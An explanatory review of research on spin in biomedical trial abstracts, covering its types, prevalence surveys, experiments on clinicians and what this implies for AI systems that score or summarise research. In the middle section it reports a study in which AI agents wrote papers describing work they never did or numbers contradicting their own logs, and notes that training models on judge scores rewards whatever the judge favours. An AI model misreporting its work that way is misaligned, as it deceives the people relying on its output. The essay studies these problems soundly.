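# What research on spin in biomedical abstracts implies for AI evaluators

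## What spin is and where AI evaluators meet it

Spin is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than the data support. Medical researchers have studied it mainly in the abstracts of clinical trials. Many of them use a 2010 definition by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, which *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* quotes. Under that definition, authors spin when they use reporting strategies, "from whatever motive", to present a treatment as beneficial although the main result was not statistically significant, or to distract the reader from that result. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, a study of acupuncture trials, also counts spin whether or not authors intended it.

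Doctors, journal editors and peer reviewers used to be the main readers of such sentences, but language models, the systems behind chatbots, now process them too. An AI evaluator is a language model that someone uses to score, rank, review or summarise research for a decision. The question is whether spin misleads AI evaluators as it can mislead people.

### Trials, p-values and abstracts

A randomised trial assigns each patient by chance to one of two or more treatment groups, called arms. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them points to either the treatment or luck. Before the trial starts, the investigators name a primary outcome, the one result they will use as the main test of the treatment. All other outcomes they measure are called secondary.

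Investigators name their main outcome in advance so that they can't later choose one that showed a difference by luck. If a treatment does nothing and a trial measures twenty independent outcomes, each with a one-in-twenty chance of showing a difference by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatments did not really differ. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05 and nonsignificant otherwise. A nonsignificant result does not show that there is no effect, since a small trial can easily miss a real one. The confidence interval is more informative because it shows, roughly, the range of effects that fit the data. The method behind a 95% interval captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated trials. If the interval is narrow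 and close to zero, any effect is probably small, but if it is wide, the size of the effect remains uncertain.

Many readers never reach the tables that report the full results. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that clinicians are 2.4 times as likely to read the abstract as the full paper, that many full articles are behind paywalls, and that the information in an abstract is enough to change most clinicians' decisions about care. Authors' choices about which results to put in the abstract and how to word its conclusion therefore matter a great deal.

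Spin differs from fabrication, where authors invent data, because every number in a spun abstract may be true. Readers can sometimes work out the correct interpretation from the text. Spin also differs from non-publication, where a trial's disappointing result never reaches readers. Outcome switching, which means reporting a different main outcome from the one named in advance, lies somewhere in between. The numbers are real and the article is published, but readers cannot see that the main outcome has changed.

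### One trial, two abstracts

*Double-blind, randomized trial comparing the efficacy and tolerability of fulvestrant versus anastrozole* (Osborne, Pippen and colleagues, 2002) compared two hormonal drugs in 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had progressed on earlier endocrine treatment. One group received a monthly injection of fulvestrant, the newer drug, and the other a daily dose of anastrozole. The primary outcome was time to progression, or how long the cancer took to get worse again.

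The hazard ratio was 0.92, with a 95.14% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14 and P = .43. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which an event happens in two groups. Here, women on fulvestrant progressed at 92% of the rate of women on anastrozole, and the interval runs from a rate 26% lower to a rate 14% higher. If the drugs were identical, a gap this large or larger would turn up in about 43 trials out of 100. The median times to progression, 5.4 months against 3.4, look further apart, but a median shows only when half of a group has progressed, while the hazard ratio uses the whole follow-up.

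A careful reader can conclude that the trial did not show a difference in time to progression and did not rule out a worthwhile advantage or a modest disadvantage for fulvestrant. Osborne and colleagues wrote that fulvestrant "was as effective as" anastrozole and, in the conclusion, that it was "at least as effective".

That is a different claim and needs a different test. To show that one drug is no worse than another, investigators set a noninferiority margin in advance, the largest loss of effect they would accept, and then check that the confidence interval rules out a larger loss. With an upper limit of 1.14, this trial would pass if the margin were 1.25 and fail if it were 1.10, but the abstract contains no margin. The investigators had designed the trial to show that fulvestrant was better, and a noninferiority test was applied only retrospectively, to this trial pooled with a second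 one. *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology*, a review of cancer trials designed to show noninferiority, treats the margin as one of the basic facts to extract from each report. Boutron's classification of spin, covered in the next section, includes claims of equivalence based on a nonsignificant result.

The conclusion also included the phrase "efficacy end points slightly favoring fulvestrant". Tumours shrank in 17.5% of patients in each group. The clinical benefit rate, which adds patients whose disease stayed stable for at least 24 weeks, was 42.2% against 36.1%, a nonsignificant difference (P = 0.26). Only the duration of response, a secondary outcome, differed significantly (ratio 1.35, P < 0.01 across all patients). The most striking figure in the abstract, a median response of 19.0 months against 10.8, covers only the women who responded,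 about 35 in each group. Randomisation made the whole groups comparable, but it doesn't guarantee that the responders were.

Boutron and colleagues later took this abstract and 29 others from cancer trials, masked the names of the drugs, and rewrote each one without spin. The result is a set of spun and neutral pairs, two versions of one abstract that differ in their spin. Yun and colleagues print the breast cancer pair in full, and the main changes are these:

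| | Spun version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | "as effective as" | "not more effective than" |
| Time to treatment failure | Absent | 4.6 against 3.3 months, P = .69 |
| Deaths | Absent | 35.4% against 33.5% |
| Clinical benefit rate | 42.2% against 36.1% | Absent |
| Median response among responders | 19.0 against 10.8 months | Absent |
| Recommendation | "an additional treatment option" | Absent |

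"Not more effective than" is the better wording because it addresses the question the trial was designed to answer. Taken literally, though, it asserts that fulvestrant has no advantage, and an interval that reaches down to 0.74 cannot establish that either. "The trial did not show that treatment A was more effective" would be exact. The two versions in the table also differ in content as well as tone. The neutral one includes two results that the spun one lacks and omits two that made the drug look good. When a reader rates the two versions differently, part of the gap may come from the facts and part from the phrasing.

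### What AI evaluators do now

The largest documented use of AI in medicine is answering doctors' questions from the published literature. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study, published in JAMA in October 2026, of 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used the OpenEvidence platform. They sent it 270 million queries in two and a half years. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment. Clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty, where they are presumably less able to notice that a conclusion goes beyond its data.

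OpenEvidence also grades research with EvidenceGrade, a feature it introduced in July 2026. EvidenceGrade scores the papers behind an answer for quality, certainty and relevance, then gives the evidence a letter from A to D. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*, an A means that the evidence comes from the best designs achievable for the question, such as randomised trials or rigorous systematic reviews. The model weighs the strength of the design, the consistency and precision of the results and how directly they apply. These criteria are sensible, and weighing precision should help with an interval as wide as the one above. But the company's description doesn't mention checking a paper's conclusion against its primary outcome, so a randomised trial with a spun abstract could still score well for its design.

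AI evaluators are already used in peer review in computer science. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence, gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review a clearly labelled AI review during its 2025 reviewing season. Generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The system gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, so its direct influence on decisions was probably limited.

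Other systems do produce verdicts. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer for AI-written papers that combines five independent reviews into one assessment. Its balanced accuracy against a machine-learning conference's real decisions was 69%, and the comparable human figure was 66%. This measures agreement with human reviewers, so if they let spin through, a model can agree with them by doing the same. Models do less well at judging research that has not been done yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 matched experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans.

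The strictest grading of AI-written research so far is in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Nine AI agents wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that scientists had supplied, and GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 submissions against conditions the scientists had set. No submission met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity test, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. Much of this is closer to fabrication than to spin, but the study is relevant to spin because the judge could detect these problems by having the code and experiment logs as well as the finished paper.

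### Three ways an evaluator can go wrong

An AI evaluator could rate the fulvestrant trial too favourably for at least three reasons, and each requires a different fix.

An AI evaluator may lack the information it needs. No reader can learn from the spun abstract alone how many women died, or whether anyone set a noninferiority margin. Outcome switching is even harder to detect, because the evidence is in a trial registry that the abstract may not mention. A more capable model given the same abstract would have the same problem. The solution is to supply more documents, as Lee and colleagues did with their logs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does something similar with papers from the *Nature* family of journals, giving the models the supplementary materials, figures and submitted code along with the main text.

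The wording may also sway the evaluator even when the information is there. P = .43 appears in both versions of the breast cancer abstract. If a model rates the treatment higher when the sentence around that number reads "as effective as", the phrasing has contributed to the higher rating, although the facts that differ between the versions may have contributed too. Researchers measure this with the spin effect, the mean score for the spun versions minus the mean score for the neutral ones. Yun and colleagues found a larger spin effect on ratings of benefit in each of the 22 models they tested than in human experts, even though many of the models could recognise spin when asked to look for it.

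Wording also affects AI judges outside medicine. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had models write a missing section of a good research paper, such as its abstract or conclusion, and then asked an AI judge to choose between that section and the expert's original. The judge chose the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the set-up, and every time when it used a standard scoring rubric. This is limited evidence about spin, because the sections also differ in content and the comparison assumes that the expert's is better. The result still matters for training, because a developer who trains models on such scores will get more of whatever the judge scores highly.

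The remaining possibility is that the evaluator learned the faulty inference in training. If medical authors often move from "no significant difference" to "equally effective", a language model trained on their writing may treat that step as ordinary reasoning. This is inherited spin, a habit of overreading or overstating evidence that a model picks up from its training text. Extra documents would not correct the habit, and an instruction to watch for spin might not either, because the model would not recognize the inference as faulty.

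Inherited spin is also harder to measure. A model that draws the faulty inference from the numbers may misread both the spun and the neutral abstract. Its spin effect would then be close to zero, the same as for a model that reads both correctly. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to give the model only the hazard ratio, the confidence interval and the p-value, and ask whether the trial showed the drugs to be equally effective. If it answers yes, the abstract's wording can't have caused the error.

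## Surveys of published abstracts: the types of spin and how common they are

A language model can learn to overstate only from text in which overstatement is common, and how often an AI evaluator encounters spin depends on how much of it journals print. Medical researchers have counted spin by hand. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), by Boutron and colleagues, introduced the method that many later teams reused with small changes. It is also the source of the definition quoted earlier.

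### How a survey works

Boutron and colleagues started with 616 reports of randomised trials from December 2006. They kept the 72 that compared parallel groups, clearly identified a primary outcome and had a nonsignificant result for it. Spin is easier to recognise in such trials. If the main test did not show a benefit, a conclusion that simply calls the treatment effective lacks its main support, and a rater can see this without knowing the whole field. Two readers then assessed each article section by section, using a form they had piloted.

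In most later surveys, two people code each abstract independently and then discuss their differences, sometimes with a third person to decide. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin, 34 of which assessed published articles. Twenty-seven of those 34 used more than one independent coder, but only two hid the authors, funder or journal from the coders. In the others, a coder's opinion of a drug company could have affected their coding.

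Coders do not always agree. In *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, kappa was 0.73 for abstract conclusions and 0.64 for abstract results. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each rater finds spin in half of the abstracts. They would then agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.73 would mean that they agreed on about 87 abstracts in 100 before discussion. That is good for a judgement of this kind, but it leaves about 13 in dispute. When researchers grade an AI evaluator against human codes, some of its apparent errors will therefore probably come from the codes.

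A count of abstracts with spin combines mild and severe cases, but many teams also grade how strong the spin in a conclusion is. On the scale that Boutron and colleagues introduced, a conclusion has a high level of spin if it does not acknowledge the nonsignificant primary outcome, expresses no uncertainty and calls for no further trials. A conclusion that acknowledges the primary result but still emphasizes a benefit has a low level. Across the surveys that used this scale, Chiu and colleagues counted high spin in 141 of 474 abstracts (30%). In the cardiovascular sample, only 5 of 93 abstract conclusions had high spin and 30 had low spin.

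### The types of spin

The original scheme covers randomised trials with nonsignificant results. It includes shifting attention to a significant secondary result, reading the nonsignificant result as equivalence or safety, and stressing a benefit anyway. Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015), in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, adapted it to studies in which chance did not decide who received the treatment. They sorted spin into three groups:

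- Misleading reporting leaves out or misdescribes something the reader needs. Hype belongs to this group.
- Inadequate interpretation draws a conclusion about the treatment that the results do not support.
- Inadequate extrapolation extends the finding to patients, treatments or outcomes that nobody studied, or turns it into advice for doctors.

Lazarus and colleagues applied the scheme to 128 abstracts from 25 journals. For each main type of spin, the table gives an example from their sample and the number of abstracts that contained that type.

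| Group | Type | Example | Abstracts (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading reporting | Harms missing or played down | A drug patch was "well tolerated"; 45 of 116 patients had adverse events and 13 stopped treatment | 34 |
| | Hype | Surgeons "could consistently obtain excellent surgical performance" | 33 |
| | Selective reporting | Online therapy helped obsessive-compulsive symptoms; the abstract omits that quality of life did not improve | 15 |
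| Inadequate interpretation | Causal language | An antiviral drug "resulted in complete resolution of retinitis"; the study followed ten patients before and after treatment | 68 |
| | Claimed safety | A stomach drug was "well tolerated"; 22 patients (16%) had adverse events possibly related to it | 15 |
| | Claimed equivalence | Mortality was "statistically similar" with two kinds of heart valve; 20-year survival was 69.3% against 56.6%, hazard ratio 1.21 (0.79 to 1.86) | 13 |
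| | Claimed benefit | Automated chest compression gave "a higher rate of survival to hospital"; odds ratio 1.69 (0.79 to 3.63) | 7 |
| Inadequate extrapolation | Advice to use the treatment | "One should not hesitate to perform an osteotomy in difficult cases", after a study of 109 patients | 25 |
| | Wider claims | A programme for colorectal cancer might also affect "other cancers or chronic diseases" | 11 |

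Of the 128 abstracts, 107 (84%) contained at least one type of spin. The most common was causal language, found in 53.1% of abstracts. It counted as spin because the study designs were too weak to support causal claims. Without randomisation, the groups may have differed from the start, and without a comparison group, researchers can't separate the drug's effect from ordinary recovery. Words such as "improve" and "effective" were enough to count, as was the phrase "this study shows that". Lazarus and colleagues made an exception for studies that used certain statistical methods to adjust for differences between groups. Most of these sentences would be acceptable after a well-run randomised trial with a clear result, so an evaluator has to check the wording against the study design.

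Hype, found in 25.8% of abstracts, is the type of spin most purely about wording. A word like "excellent" adds praise but no evidence. But Lazarus and colleagues also counted as hype some descriptions of results that fell short of statistical significance, such as "a tendency towards lower all-cause mortality" for a result with p = 0.12. That phrase is closer to claiming that the treatment has a benefit than to praising it. The 33 abstracts counted as hype therefore include some that do more than add empty adjectives.

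The types also differ in whether a reader can detect them from the abstract alone. In the heart valve example, the hazard ratio and its interval are enough to show that "similar" is too strong. In the online therapy example, nothing in the abstract indicates that a quality-of-life result is missing. Lazarus and colleagues could find the omission because they also read the full article.

Systematic reviews, which collect and often pool all the trials on a question, have additional types of spin. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues listed 39 types in *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses was developed* (2016), and 21 of these can occur in an abstract. One abstract failed to mention that only 8 of the 36 included trials contributed to the main analysis. Another review concluded that albumin, a protein solution given to seriously ill patients, "is a safe treatment",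 but the pooled relative risk of death was 1.11, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.28, so the data were compatible with a 28% increase in deaths. In an example of extrapolation, a psoriasis review covered a whole class of drugs but drew its conclusion about one of them.

Surveys can put the same type of spin in different groups among the three. Lazarus and colleagues put unsupported advice to doctors under extrapolation, while Yavchitz and colleagues put it under interpretation. Counts of single types are therefore safer to compare across surveys than group totals.

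Yavchitz and colleagues also asked members of Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, to rank the 21 types of spin in abstracts by how likely each was to distort a reader's interpretation. The 122 participants ranked unsupported recommendations for practice first, then misleading titles, then selective reporting. The ranking is expert opinion about descriptions of spin, and nobody measured what readers concluded from real abstracts. Only about a quarter of the people invited took part. The harm also depends on the case. Yavchitz and colleagues point out that hiding a drug's heart risks is worse than leaving out nausea.

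### How common spin is

Boutron and colleagues found spin in the abstract's conclusions for 42 of their 72 trials with nonsignificant results (58.3%, 95% confidence interval 46.1% to 69.8%). In 17 of those trials, the conclusions dealt only with the treatment's effectiveness. The abstract's conclusions, which are the part of an article that busy readers are most likely to see, had spin more often than the abstract's results section (27 of 72), the title (13) or the conclusions of the main text (36).

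Later surveys of similar trials gave similar figures. Chiu and colleagues found five measurements of how common spin was in abstracts, ranging from 40.0% to 68.1% with a median of 60.5%. The cardiovascular survey, which covered six leading journals from 2015 to 2017, found spin in 53 of 93 abstracts (57%). *Cross-sectional study assessing visual abstracts of randomized trials*, by Duran, Boutron and colleagues, covered trials published between January 2021 and March 2023. Of the 101 with nonsignificant results, 56 had spin in the written abstract and 58 in the visual abstract, the graphic summary that some journals print alongside it. The surveys sampled different journals, so they can't establish a trend, but spin was still common in the 2021 to 2023 trials.

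Outside this kind of trial, the rates vary widely. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) found spin in 25 of 71 trials (35%) of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (Tier, Verveer and colleagues, 2026) found it in 97% of 160 trials. The review *Spin in dental publications* lists surveys with rates from 30% to 86%.

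Much of the variation between surveys comes from which trials they include. Singstock and colleagues included trials whatever their result, and found spin in 14 of the 22 with a nonsignificant primary outcome but in only 9 of the 46 with a significant one. After adjustment for trial phase, funding and other features, the odds of spin in trials that met their primary outcome were 0.15 times the odds in the others, though the size of the difference is very uncertain (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.70). Chiu and colleagues found the same pattern across surveys. In the two that measured spin in abstracts of ordinary randomised trials without selecting for nonsignificant results, the rates were 9.6% and 22.9%. The familiar figure of nearly 60% applies to trials that missed their primary outcome, so it would be a poor estimate of how often an AI evaluator encounters spin in a mixed set of abstracts.

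The coding rules matter about as much. Tier and colleagues used a seven-item checklist on which an abstract fails if it does not mention adverse events, and 144 of 160 failed on that item. Many researchers would call this incomplete reporting rather than spin, and in a 250-word abstract it may just reflect a lack of space. When a trial named no primary outcome, the team treated every outcome as primary, so there were more nonsignificant primary results to misreport. Still, 77% of the abstracts presented a nonsignificant primary result too enthusiastically, so the rate would be high even under a stricter definition.

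Chung, Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials*, coded 147 pilot studies in hip and knee replacement. A pilot study is a small study that tests whether a larger one is feasible, so the team counted it as spin when authors stressed how well the treatment worked instead of feasibility. They found some form of spin in 116 abstracts (79%). The abstract of a full-sized trial, by contrast, is meant to report how well the treatment works.

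A longer checklist also raises the share of abstracts found to contain spin, even if each type is no more common. If seven types each occurred independently in 20% of abstracts, 79% of abstracts (1 − 0.8⁷) would contain at least one. Real types of spin tend to occur together, which makes the effect smaller, but the share still depends heavily on how many types the coders look for.

For inherited spin, it is more useful to know how often particular types occur than how common spin is overall. The inference in the fulvestrant abstract is claimed equivalence, which is fairly uncommon in explicit form. It appeared in 10.2% of the non-randomised abstracts, in the conclusions of 9 of the 93 cardiovascular abstracts and in 5 of the 71 myeloma trials. In some fields, though, it is the most common type. *Spin in dental publications* reports this for the conclusions of trial abstracts, and Chiu and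 colleagues cite seven surveys of trials with nonsignificant results that found the same.

Choosing the right test in advance does not prevent the error either. *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients* (Hernandez, Pasupuleti and colleagues, 2013) examined 42 noninferiority trials of HIV treatment. Noninferiority was inconclusive or not established in 16 of them, but 11 of those 16 trial reports still highlighted noninferiority or equivalence.

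Human coders produced all of these figures, though Perlis has since made a count with a language model. The coders worked mostly from the published articles, so they probably missed many cases of outcome switching.

### Funding and motive

The surveys do not clearly show that industry funding leads to more spin. Chiu and colleagues pooled seven reports covering 1,110 studies and found spin 1.08 times as common in industry-funded studies, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.34. They concluded that industry studies "were no more likely to have spin", which is too strong because the interval includes a rate a third higher. The cardiovascular survey found no significant association between spin and funding, or between spin and the first and last authors' declared conflicts of interest.

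Two surveys from 2026 differ on which type of funding is associated with more spin. Singstock and colleagues found spin in 8 of the 12 myeloma trials with nonprofit funding and 14 of the 54 with industry or mixed funding. However, only 5 of the 12 nonprofit trials met their primary outcome, compared with 30 of the 37 funded by industry alone, and spin is more common when trials miss their primary outcome. After they adjusted for this and other features, funding was no longer a significant predictor of spin. Among the pilot studies, Chung and colleagues found spin in 22 of 23 with private funding and 16 of 21 with not-for-profit funding. With groups this small, that difference could easily be chance.

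None of these counts measures intent, because coders see only the finished text. Evidence of intent is rare, but Chiu and colleagues describe one study in which researchers had access to internal company documents. In an email with the word "spinning" in its subject line, the sender asked how to make a comparison sound better than it looked on the graphs. Yavchitz and colleagues list other possible sources of spin: ignorance of scientific standards, unconscious prejudice, and young researchers' imitation of what others have written. Imitation is the most relevant to language models, since a model can copy a phrase without having any stake in the drug.

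### Reading nonsignificance as no effect

These surveys look only for errors that favor the treatment. Yavchitz and colleagues explicitly left out reporting that understates a treatment's benefit, because earlier work on spin had not considered it. But authors also make the opposite error of treating a nonsignificant result as proof that a treatment does nothing.

*A review of high impact journals* (Hemming, Javid and Taljaard, 2022) examined the abstracts of 50 randomised trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, published between 2017 and 2020 in four leading general medical journals. It classified 28 conclusions (56%) as stating that the treatments did not differ. Another 19 said only that the difference was not significant, which is correct but tells the reader little. Two favoured one treatment, and one acknowledged that the result was inconclusive. Nearly all the abstracts contained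 the numbers needed for a more informative conclusion, since 48 of the 50 included a confidence interval.

ORBITA, a trial in 230 patients with chest pain from narrowed heart arteries, shows the problem. The investigators compared a procedure to open the artery with a placebo procedure. Exercise time increased by 16.6 seconds more with the real procedure (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 42.0, P = 0.20), and the abstract concluded that the procedure did not increase exercise time by more than a placebo. But the investigators had designed the trial to detect a gain of 30 seconds, which is well inside the interval. The interval implies a standard error of about 13 seconds. On the usual normal approximation, a result of 16.6 seconds is about 1.3 times as probable if the true gain is 30 seconds as if it is zero, so the trial is weak evidence for a 30-second gain over no gain.

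Sometimes "no effect" is close to the truth. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, likewise compared the hypothesis of no effect with the benefit that investigators had specified in advance, across many trials. For 117 results, 69% of those they examined, the data favoured no effect by a factor of more than ten. P-values did not reliably identify these results. Investigators often plan for an unrealistically large benefit, so strong evidence against the planned benefit can leave open a smaller one that is still worthwhile.

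The figure of 28 in 50 is an upper estimate of outright mistakes, because Hemming and colleagues did not check whether each interval excluded every benefit that would matter to patients, so some of the conclusions may have been right. They also counted phrases such as "did not reduce" and "was no more effective than placebo" as statements of no difference, although they accept that many of these are technically defensible. They object that a doctor will read such phrases as "it doesn't work", and that only four of the 50 abstracts gave any justification for a finding of no difference.

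Claims that two treatments are equivalent and claims that a treatment has no effect rest on the same faulty inference, from "we did not detect a difference" to "there is no difference". In a comparison with an established drug, this error makes the new drug look as good as the old one, and coders record it as spin. In a comparison with a placebo, it makes a possibly useful treatment look worthless, but most surveys of spin do not count it. A model that learned this inference from medical abstracts could make both errors, and a test that checks only for exaggerated benefit would miss the second.

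Efforts to avoid spin may encourage the opposite error. Hemming and colleagues suggest that editors and reviewers sometimes insist on terms like "non-significant" because they don't want to be seen to allow spin. The neutral version of the fulvestrant abstract uses the phrase "not more effective than", which nearly matches one that Hemming and colleagues classify as a statement of no difference. A researcher who treats such rewrites as the correct answer will reward an AI evaluator for being too pessimistic about inconclusive trials. Hemming and colleagues offer a wording that avoids both errors: "whilst not statistically significant, the findings do not rule out a positive effect". To test for both, a researcher would have to let the evaluator call a trial inconclusive, and count that as correct when the confidence interval includes both no effect and a worthwhile benefit.

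## Randomised experiments on readers

Surveys show how often abstracts contain spin, but not whether it misleads readers. Readers might ignore the wording, or trust a trial less because of it. To test whether spin misleads them, researchers have randomly assigned readers to a spun or a neutral version of the same text.

### The SPIIN trial

The best known of these experiments is SPIIN, which Boutron and colleagues reported in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). Its 30 pairs of cancer abstracts include the fulvestrant pair, and Yun and colleagues later gave the same pairs to language models.

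ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact of "Spin" on the Interpretation of Results of Randomized Trials* reproduces the investigators' registered plan. They chose published reports of two-arm trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome and spin in the abstract's conclusion. They left out trials with fewer than 100 patients, abstracts whose spin concerned only safety, and a few unusual types. Of the 30 abstracts, 10 had a high level of spin and 20 a low level. One researcher rewrote each abstract, keeping it within 25 words of its original length, and another checked the result. Both versions called the drugs "treatment A" and "comparator B" and omitted the authors, journal and title, so readers had to judge from the text.

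The 300 readers were clinicians who had published trials, ran registered ones or reviewed French national grants. Half read a spun abstract and half a neutral one. Each clinician read only one abstract, and the plan was for five clinicians to read each version. They thought they were taking part in a general survey about interpreting abstracts. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average answers to the five questions, each on a scale from 0 to 10:

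| Question | Spun | Neutral | Difference | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would treatment A benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 | .030 |
| How rigorous were the methods? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | .034 |
| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | .18 |
| Are you interested in reading the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.77 | .029 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.64 | .061 |

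Journals had published the spun abstracts, and the investigators wrote the neutral versions, so the experiment tested spin at the strength that real authors use. The ASCO Post wrongly describes the spun abstracts as rewrites.

The 95% confidence interval for spin's effect on perceived benefit, the primary outcome, ran from 0.07 to 1.35 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a negligible effect to one of more than a point. None of the results for the four secondary questions would stay significant after a strict correction for multiple testing.

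The published abstract gives the interval for rigour as −1.13 to 0.05, which is almost certainly a misprint. The interval includes zero, which conflicts with the p-value of .034, and its midpoint is −0.54 instead of −0.59. An upper limit of −0.05 fixes both problems, so a minus sign is probably missing. Chiu and colleagues repeat the misprint in their review. Tier and colleagues reverse the result, stating that clinicians rated the methods as more rigorous when the abstract had spin.

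Readers of the spun abstracts rated the treatment as more beneficial but the trial as less rigorous. Missing information may partly explain the lower ratings for rigour. Some of the spun abstracts did not identify the primary outcome or fully report its result, and a trial looks more rigorous when its abstract does both. Some readers may also have noticed the overstatement and rated the trial lower because of it. Anyone who tests an AI evaluator should therefore ask it about benefit and rigour separately, because the two effects could cancel out in a single overall score.

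### How large the effect is

A difference of 0.71 points is easier to judge against the ordinary variation between readers. The confidence interval is enough to work this out approximately:

standard error ≈ (1.35 − 0.07) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.33

standard deviation ≈ 0.33 / √(1/150 + 1/150) ≈ 2.8

effect size ≈ 0.71 / 2.8 ≈ 0.25

The spin effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small. The investigators had planned for an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, based on a one-point difference and a standard deviation of 2.5.

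If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random reader of a spun abstract would give a higher score than a random reader of a neutral one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if spin had no effect. The share of readers scoring the treatment above 5 would rise from about 23% to 31%. The average was below the midpoint even with spin, so most of these clinicians still doubted the treatment. But a small shift in the average can matter when a decision depends on a cut-off, such as using scores to choose which studies to read or fund.

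*The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts* (2026) is the closest study to a repeat of SPIIN. Its 190 participants, all clinicians or clinical researchers, each read one version of one of ten abstracts about behavioural treatments for depression. Every original abstract claimed a benefit even though at least one primary outcome was nonsignificant. Readers of the spun versions rated the treatment 0.53 points more effective (95% interval −0.01 to 1.07). The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 1.8, close enough to 1 that it barely favours either.

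The published conclusion is that spin "did not convincingly impact" readers' perceptions. This does not show that spin has no effect, because the interval includes SPIIN's 0.71. Relative to the variation between readers, the effect was about 0.3 standard deviations, slightly larger than SPIIN's. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a spin effect of about 0.6 points, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.0. Together, the two experiments support a small effect on professional readers more strongly than either does alone.

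*Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?* (Khanpara and Prakash, 2021) reports a trial that also points this way. Physiotherapists were given one of two versions of a single abstract. Those who read the original, which contained spin, were moderately more confident in the treatment, and most of them did not spot the spin. Because the trial used only one abstract, the result could depend on its particular wording.

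### When only the conclusion changes

In SPIIN, the two versions differed in their results sections as well as their wording. *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* (Shinohara and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of the conclusion alone. The researchers took five psychiatric trial abstracts that claimed a benefit although some or all primary outcomes were nonsignificant. Where an abstract did not state the primary outcome or its result, they added it to both versions. They then rewrote the conclusion in one version, usually as "Intervention A was not more effective than control B". The readers were 567 Japanese primary care doctors.

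The overstated conclusions did not make the treatments look better. Doctors rated the treatments' benefit at an average of 4.10 out of 10 when the conclusion was overstated and 4.18 when it was neutral. The spin effect was −0.07 (interval −0.42 to 0.28), so an increase as large as SPIIN's 0.71 is hard to reconcile with these data. The doctors did notice a difference between the versions, rating the overstated conclusions 0.97 points less valid (interval 0.59 to 1.36), an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

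Participants' answers about how they read suggest why. About 42% said they usually start with an abstract's conclusion, but when asked which part they had relied on most for these ratings, 63% chose the results and only 16% the conclusion. Because the abstracts reported the primary result, most participants could check the claim against it.

The overstatement was also fairly mild. One original conclusion reported "strong evidence" that exercise did not relieve hot flushes, then mentioned possible small improvements in sleep and mood. Another acknowledged that the treatment had not improved symptoms. Neither was likely to make readers think the main test had succeeded. The experiment is good evidence that mild overstatement does little harm when the primary result is visible, but weaker evidence about conclusions that completely hide a trial's failure.

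In *The Influence of Promotional Language on Evaluations of Biomedical Literature*, Millar and Budgell tested hype alone by adding six common promotional phrases, such as "convincing evidence" and "carefully designed", to four abstracts from spinal care journals. By January 2025, 36 chiropractic students had rated abstracts on a 10-point scale for rigour, novelty, the researchers' competence and how likely they were to apply the findings. The estimated effect of hype was 0.067 points, which was not statistically significant. These are interim results from a small group, so a modest effect remains possible. One of the phrases, "conducted by an experienced radiologist", also describes who did the work, which a reader could reasonably take into account.

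### Experience and general strictness

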